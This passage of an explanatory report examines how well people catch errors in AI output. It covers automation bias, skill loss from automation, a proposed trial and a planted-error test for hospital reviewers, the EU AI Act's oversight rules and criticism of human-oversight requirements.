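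These results make the change of strategy look more sensible. An experienced user who stops approving each command loses a check that catches about one dangerous command in seven, but may gain time to read the plans. The results don't show that experienced users spend the time that way.

Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing human approval with an automated check, so a poor human score helped its case. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a dangerous command couldn't damage anything of theirs. They might have been more careful with their own files.

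### Questioning polished output

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs of checking in 9,830 conversations with its chatbot from one week in January 2026. It compared the 1,209 conversations in which the chatbot made something, such as a document or an app, with the rest.

| What users did | Difference when the chatbot made something |
|---|---|
| Explained their goal | +14.7 points |
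| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Gave examples | +13.4 points |
| Asked the model to explain its reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |

Users applied more of the skills that prompting courses teach but did less checking. Anthropic suggests that users may see no need to question output that looks finished. Consultants in the BCG experiment similarly trusted GPT-4's polished work.

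Anthropic lists other explanations that are just as plausible. People who ask for an app can test it by running it, which leaves no trace in the conversation. Factual accuracy also matters less in designing a web page than in answering a medical question. The decreases are small enough that a modest difference in the kinds of task could explain them.

The index also found that users who refined their requests over several messages were 5.6 times as likely to question the model's reasoning. Longer conversations offer more opportunities to do so, which may explain part of the difference.

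None of this shows whether people question AI less as they gain experience. Anthropic plans to compare new and experienced users but did not do so in this study.

### Familiarity with AI

Someone who becomes skilled with AI could catch fewer of its errors if that skill makes them trust it more, even if their domain skill and habits are intact. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn on the link between familiarity with AI and trust in it, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI. The researchers also measured participants' knowledge of AI and experience with it.

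People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

If the pattern is causal, a short introduction to AI could be worse than none, because it would move people from mild distrust to too much trust. The half-hour overview in the BCG experiment may have had a similar effect. But Horowitz and Kahn randomly assigned only the advice, and not how familiar people were with AI. People who know a lot about AI differ from others in education, occupation and probably much else, so the curve doesn't predict how one person's trust will change as they learn more.

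Other evidence on familiarity with AI is mixed. In one pair of studies, people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately, but in the debugging experiment with students, frequent chatbot users were less affected by sycophancy. It is too early to tell employers that experience with AI makes people better or worse at catching its errors.

### Do overseers need the skills that AI replaces?

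The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial process control. Automation leaves people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, but removes the daily practice that would maintain the skills they need to do so. She also pointed out that the first generation of monitors relies on skills it acquired by doing the work by hand, which later generations will not have.

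The World Economic Forum's July 2026 article *The oversight paradox* applies the argument to AI. A lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing them may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The article concludes that better AI can weaken oversight, and that "capability and oversight risk rise together".

Shen and Tamkin's experiment is probably the best evidence for the argument, since AI reduced learning most in debugging, which people need to supervise a coding agent. But the article's own conclusion is too strong, because with a better system fewer errors may get through even if people catch a smaller share of its errors. The loss of skill matters most when the remaining errors are very harmful, or when the system breaks down and people have to do the work themselves.

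The main counter-argument is that reviewing work takes different skills from doing it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseers who take over from an AI, domain experts who judge its outputs, and technical staff who watch for faults. A developer who can't read brain scans can still notice from performance figures that a system is getting worse at reading them. Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument. They left code writing out of their quiz, partly because they expect remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI writes more code.

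In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation". When software reliably spots growths, a doctor can focus more on inspecting the whole bowel surface and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this harmless unless hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is missing or wrong. This could reasonably happen, but they also say the study shows it happening already, although the study measured a decline in one skill and no improvement in any other.

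Which side is right depends largely on the type of error. If the software marks a harmless fold as a growth, the doctor only has to judge the marked spot. But if it misses a growth, the doctor has to search the bowel unaided, which is the skill the Polish study measured. Similarly, a contract reviewer can judge a bad clause by reading it, but has to know what a good contract contains to notice that a clause is missing.

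The counter-argument is therefore stronger for commission errors than for omission errors. The graders who kept grading showed that knowing how to do the work isn't enough to make someone a good overseer. But someone who couldn't do the work at all would have trouble noticing what an AI had left out.

### Practising without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend preserving skills through "AI-off practice", periods of routine work or simulation with the software disabled. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who also wrote to the journal, recommend it for trainees.

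The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that practice without AI is enough. After AI was introduced, its doctors did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without the software, yet they found fewer adenomas in those examinations than they had before. If AI use caused the drop, working without AI about half the time wasn't enough to prevent it. One possible reason is that doctors get no feedback on what they miss in an ordinary colonoscopy.

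Aviation has the longest experience with the problem, because autopilots have flown most of a typical airline flight for decades. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, and found that pilots with less recent practice flew less precisely. The US Federal Aviation Administration had already advised airlines in 2013 to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow.

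*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) is more relevant to people who check AI. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

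Most AI takes over thinking rather than hand movements, so these results suggest practising judgement. A lawyer might list the risks in a contract before seeing the AI's list, which would exercise more of the relevant skill than typing out standard clauses. How people supervise may also matter, since pilots in the study who kept their minds on the flight kept more of their skill. But the study had only 16 pilots and didn't randomly assign attention, so it can't show that paying attention preserved the skill.

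Practicing without AI on real cases can cause harm if the AI is useful. A doctor who switches off the software to practice may miss a growth that it would have caught. Recorded cases avoid this risk. They also allow feedback, because the instructor already knows what each recording contains.

Working without AI wouldn't necessarily preserve the habit of checking it. In the Berlin spacecraft experiments, finding faults by hand didn't teach students to watch for the aid's missed alarms. An employer who wants to preserve both the skill and the habit would probably need to have staff practice working without the AI and also practice catching planted errors.

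### A trial that could settle the matter

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each person works for a time with AI and for a time without it, in random order. This design suits effects that wear off quickly. If a skill takes months to recover, people who start with AI will still be impaired during their period without it, and the comparison will understate the harm. A trial with separate groups, one working with AI and one without, avoids this problem.

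An employer introducing an AI tool could choose at random which staff get it first. One group would work without the tool, another would work with it, and a third would work with it but also regularly practice on recorded cases without it. Each group would include both newcomers and experienced staff, to separate skills that people lose from skills they never acquire.

Everyone would take the same tests at the start and again after three, six and twelve months, with new material each time.

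| Test | What a decline would mean |
|---|---|
| Doing the work without AI | Loss of domain skill |
| Reviewing AI output after being told that it contains errors | Loss of the ability to recognise errors |
| Unannounced planted errors in ordinary work | Loss of that ability or of the habit of checking |

If people with AI caught as many errors as people without it when told to expect them, but missed more when not told, they would still be able to check but would no longer do it routinely. The review tests would need to include good outputs as well as bad ones, to show whether people had become worse at telling them apart (lower sensitivity, or d′) or only more trusting.

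The researchers could test whether skill with AI in itself makes people worse at catching errors by giving a prompting course to a random half of the people using AI. They could also take the AI away at the end and retest everyone a few months later to see whether any loss was temporary.

The trial wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose people without AI catch 60% of planted errors, people with AI catch 50%, and each person reviews 20 errors per test. If people differ moderately in skill, about 56 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting it separately among newcomers and experienced staff would take about twice as many people.

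Keeping people in their assigned groups for a year would be harder. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, in sessions that lasted about an hour. Researchers running a year-long study would need to log AI use and compare the groups as originally assigned, since dropping people who broke the rule would leave an unusually disciplined group.

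The tests could also hide the decline they are meant to measure, because looking for planted errors is good practice. Some people in each group should therefore take only the final test. If they did worse than colleagues who had taken every test, the employer would learn that a few tests a year help maintain the skill.

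## Testing and requiring competence in oversight

Few employers will run a year-long trial, but any employer can test whether its overseers catch errors. Most measures of AI skill don't test this. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a November 2026 paper, cites a review in which only three of 16 AI literacy scales had people perform a task. Knowledge tests are a poor substitute, because someone who knows that models invent facts can still miss one when they have two minutes to check a document.

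The paper recommends work-sample tests, in which people do a piece of the real job. In tests of checking, catching errors and leaving correct content alone are separate objectives, and people must meet both to pass. The paper's researchers work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test along these lines, and they have tried the grading only on simulated candidates. The principles are sensible, but there is no evidence yet that people who pass such a test oversee AI better at work.

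### A sample test

A hospital that wants to test the clinicians who review its AI-written replies to patients could proceed as follows.

1. Two experienced clinicians read a few hundred recent drafts and record the real mistakes, which show what kinds of error to plant.
2. They assemble 60 drafts. Twenty contain one planted error each: ten say something the chart contradicts or doesn't support, and ten leave out something the patient needs to know. The other 40 are correct, but ten of those include something surprising, such as an unusually high dose that the chart confirms.
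3. Two other clinicians review the set without a time limit. The hospital drops any error they can't find and any "correct" draft they have good reason to reject.
4. The reviewers taking the test get the charts, their usual tools and two hours. That is two minutes per draft, which should match their pace at work. They know that some drafts are wrong, but not how many.
5. They approve or reject each draft. If they reject it, they name the error and the line in the chart that exposes it.
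6. To pass, they must catch at least 16 of the 20 errors and reject no more than 4 of the 40 good drafts.

Asking reviewers why they rejected a draft matters because someone who objects only to its cold tone hasn't noticed the wrong dose in it. Overall accuracy would be a poor basis for passing reviewers, since someone who approved all 60 drafts unread would score 67% by being right about the 40 without errors. The hospital can also calculate d′, which measures how well a reviewer distinguishes drafts with errors from those without. To handle perfect scores, the paper suggests adding 0.5 to every reviewer's hits and 1 to the number of drafts with errors, then adding 0.5 to their false alarms and 1 to the number of drafts without errors.

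Candidates shouldn't earn points for finishing before the time limit. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends recording time but not scoring it, because candidates who don't read the AI's output will always finish fastest.

In the paper, a serious failure can also override good work elsewhere. That makes sense for missing a fatal dose, but it can be harsh on good reviewers. If 4 of the 20 errors could kill a patient, a reviewer who catches 95% of such errors would still miss at least one nearly a fifth of the time. A single serious miss is a better reason for more training and a second test than for removing someone from the job.

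The hospital must also decide whether reviewers can use AI during the test. When the researchers gave a current language model a draft with planted errors and the source material, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. A reviewer could pass by pasting in both documents and copying the answer. Prohibiting AI during the test would prevent this, but if reviewers have such a tool at work, the hospital should first find out how well the tool catches errors on its own. If it catches the planted errors reliably, the hospital can run it on every draft automatically and test reviewers on the errors it misses.

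### How much one score shows

A short test gives only a rough estimate of an individual's ability. Suppose the hospital plants only 10 errors and a reviewer catches 8. The best estimate of the reviewer's detection rate is 80%, but a much better or much worse reviewer could have got the same score by chance.

The exact binomial method puts limits on this. The lower limit is the detection rate at which a reviewer would catch 8 or more errors only 2.5% of the time. For a rate of 44.4%, that chance is

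45 × 0.444⁸ × 0.556² + 10 × 0.444⁹ × 0.556 + 0.444¹⁰ ≈ 0.025

The three terms are the chances of catching exactly 8, 9 and 10 errors. The upper limit, about 97%, is the catch rate at which the reviewer would catch 8 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The reviewer might therefore miss more than half of all errors or almost none.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Detection rates compatible with the result (95% interval) |
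|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

At 95% confidence, a reviewer who catches all 10 errors in a test could still be missing up to 26% of errors. Showing that a reviewer misses fewer than 10% requires 29 catches without a miss, and showing fewer than 5% requires 59.

These figures hold only if all the errors are equally hard to catch. But people's performance on one task only weakly predicts their performance on another, so a good score on catching wrong doses is weak evidence that a reviewer will catch omitted allergies. If 5 of the 20 errors are omitted allergies, a reviewer who catches all five could still miss up to 45% of such errors at work.

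The next table shows how four reviewers would do on the sample test. A, B and C are from the earlier signal detection example, and D is new.

| Reviewer | Errors caught in the long run | Good drafts rejected in the long run | Chance of passing | Chance if 14 catches were enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| D | 60% | 2% | 5% | 25% |
| B | 80% | 15% | 17% | 24% |
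| C | 80% | 2% | 63% | 91% |

The test almost always fails A, and usually fails B for rejecting too many good drafts. But C, the best of the four, fails more than a third of the time, because the pass mark is the same as C's true detection rate. Lowering the mark to 14 mostly fixes this but passes D one time in four. The hospital should retest anyone who scores near the mark, using new drafts, before deciding about that person.

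It can learn about its reviewers as a group much faster. If ten reviewers each face 20 errors and together catch 160 of the 200, the group's rate is probably between 74% and 85%. The true range is somewhat wider, particularly if all ten see the same 20 errors.

All of this measures whether people can find errors when they expect them, so the hospital also needs to plant some errors in ordinary work without announcing them.

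### Model updates and leaked answers

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats a new AI model as a new version of the test, partly because small changes can remove the mistake a question depends on. In one case, the researchers added six facts to the background material that made no difference to the human task. The model made the relevant mistake in 9 of 10 runs before the change and 4 of 10 after it.

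Planted errors can become outdated when the model is updated. After an update, the hospital's clinicians should read a sample of the new drafts and replace planted errors that the new model no longer makes. Keeping some old drafts in the test helps explain a change in scores. If reviewers do as well as before on the old drafts but worse on the new ones, the new model's errors are probably harder to spot.

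Staff may also learn the answers, since colleagues talk and people remember striking mistakes. Drawing each test at random from a bank of 300 drafts helps, but two tests of 60 drafts would still share 12 on average. The hospital can check for this by adding new drafts to each test. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors from earlier tests but only 60% of equally difficult new ones, they have probably learned the answers.

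Some learning of this kind is welcome. If clinicians start checking allergies because the test includes them, patients benefit. But in the Berlin spacecraft experiments, people improved only at the kind of checking they had practised, so a test that always contains the same kinds of error could narrow what reviewers look for. The hospital should vary the kinds of error as well as the drafts.

### What EU law requires

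Three articles of the European Union's AI Act directly concern overseers' competence. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from deployers, which use them at work. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendments came into force on 27 July, three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

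| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, with new wording since July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build systems that people can oversee effectively | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 |

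The Digital Omnibus weakened Article 4 of the EU AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new text together. Organisations previously had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary model. Employers still have to take measures, but they don't have to show that the measures worked. Article 4 doesn't mention catching errors, so a course that mostly teaches prompting might well satisfy it.

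Article 14 is closer to oversight training. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to understand the systems' limits, detect anomalies, override output and stop the systems. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on AI output, which the article calls automation bias. This requires awareness, but explaining automation bias only partly helped Skitka's students and had no detectable effect on the professional pilots.

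Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Because the article lists competence separately from training, a certificate of attendance arguably isn't enough. But the article doesn't define competence, set a detection rate or require a test.

Article 14 requires two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities may be exempt in some cases. If each person caught 80% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% would get past both. People looking at the same two similar faces will often make the same mistake, so the real figure would be higher.

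The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, Article 4 is the only one of the three that binds employers. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

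The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for some products if other EU safety law protects people equally well. The Commission planned to write guidelines in 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on deployers' duties, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. These guidelines would be a natural place to say what evidence of competence an employer needs.

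### Guidance for American clinicians

A brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the overseer's problem more fully than the AI Act does. It says clinicians are turning from decision-makers into reviewers of AI output, "the final filter", and warns that people aren't always effective or consistent reviewers. Besides complacency and automation bias, it lists functional fixedness, here meaning difficulty thinking beyond the diagnosis the AI suggested. It also notes that people remember information better when they produce it themselves. A doctor who lets software write the notes may recall less about the patient, which would make an omission harder to notice.

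In response, the brief calls for understanding what AI can and can't do and for attention to the human factors that shape clinicians' trust in it. These recommendations concern knowledge, and neither the brief nor the AI Act calls for clinicians to show that they can find a wrong dose in a plausible draft.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requirements like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because officials can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard. They also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for the algorithm's mistakes to the reviewer.

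The experiments on wrong AI advice strongly support this objection. Gaube and colleagues, who favour human oversight, also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company can't avoid the EU's high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. Having a person involved "has no effect on the classification of the system", according to the guidelines as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* reports that the drafts treat oversight as a compliance requirement for high-risk systems. But a company that follows all the rules can still have reviewers who miss most errors.

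The best reply is to require evidence that the oversight works. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using one at all and show empirical evidence for the human oversight they plan. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox similarly recommends that rules require "a demonstrated ability to override the system" rather than just a reviewer's presence. Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a course certificate can't show.

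Testing reviewers with planted errors works only if a bad result has consequences. If reviewers fail and the system stays in use, the test just helps make the system look safe. Vendors and employers also have a reason to plant easy errors, so someone independent should choose the errors.

Tests could make the blame problem worse, since a reviewer with a certificate is easier to blame for a missed error. But if a hospital knows that its reviewers catch 80% of errors and keeps using the software, it has accepted that the other 20% will get through. The hospital should answer for those misses, unless a reviewer didn't do the checks at all.

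### Training reviewers or changing the system

Suppose the hospital's software writes 10,000 drafts a month and 1% of them are wrong. At two minutes each, review takes 333 hours. If each rejected draft takes five minutes to replace, reviewers like C, who reject 2% of good drafts, add about 17 hours of needless rewriting. Reviewers like B, who reject 15% of good drafts, add about 124 hours while catching the same number of errors.

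| Option | Wrong drafts | Share caught | Wrong replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Train reviewers | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Improve the software | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Do both | 50 | 80% | 10 |

In this example, halving the software's errors helps patients as much as raising the reviewers' detection rate from 60% to 80%. The table slightly overstates the benefit of the software option, because people tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. But training has to continue as staff leave and models change, and a software fix works even when reviewers are tired.

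Software is the better remedy when the same mistake keeps recurring. If drafts often give the wrong dose, a program will check every dose against the chart more reliably than a clinician reading the two-hundredth draft. Gaube and colleagues count redesigning or retraining a system as a form of oversight, alongside correcting individual outputs. The hospital would learn what to fix from reviewers' records of the errors they catch.

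Training also can't make up for a lack of time or evidence. The graders in the workshops had less than 15 seconds per answer, so no course would have let them check every one. Reviewers also need to see a patient's chart to catch a dose that contradicts it.

Sometimes the required detection rate is a sign that the plan is unrealistic. If 2% of drafts are wrong and the hospital will tolerate one wrong reply in 1,000, reviewers have to catch 95% of errors. Overseers in most of the experiments fell far short of that. If only 0.3% of drafts were wrong, catching two-thirds of the errors would be enough.

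Careful checking can also use up the time the AI was supposed to save. Clinicians in New York replied about 20 seconds faster with a draft, so if checking takes more than 20 seconds longer, replying without a draft is faster. The hospital could still keep the drafts for low-risk messages, such as those about appointments, and have clinicians write the rest.

Withdrawing the software makes sense if trained reviewers still let too many errors through and people do better without it. In the Australian prescribing experiment, students working alone missed about half of the dangerous drugs. Before withdrawing its software, the hospital should have some clinicians answer the same messages without AI and count their mistakes too.
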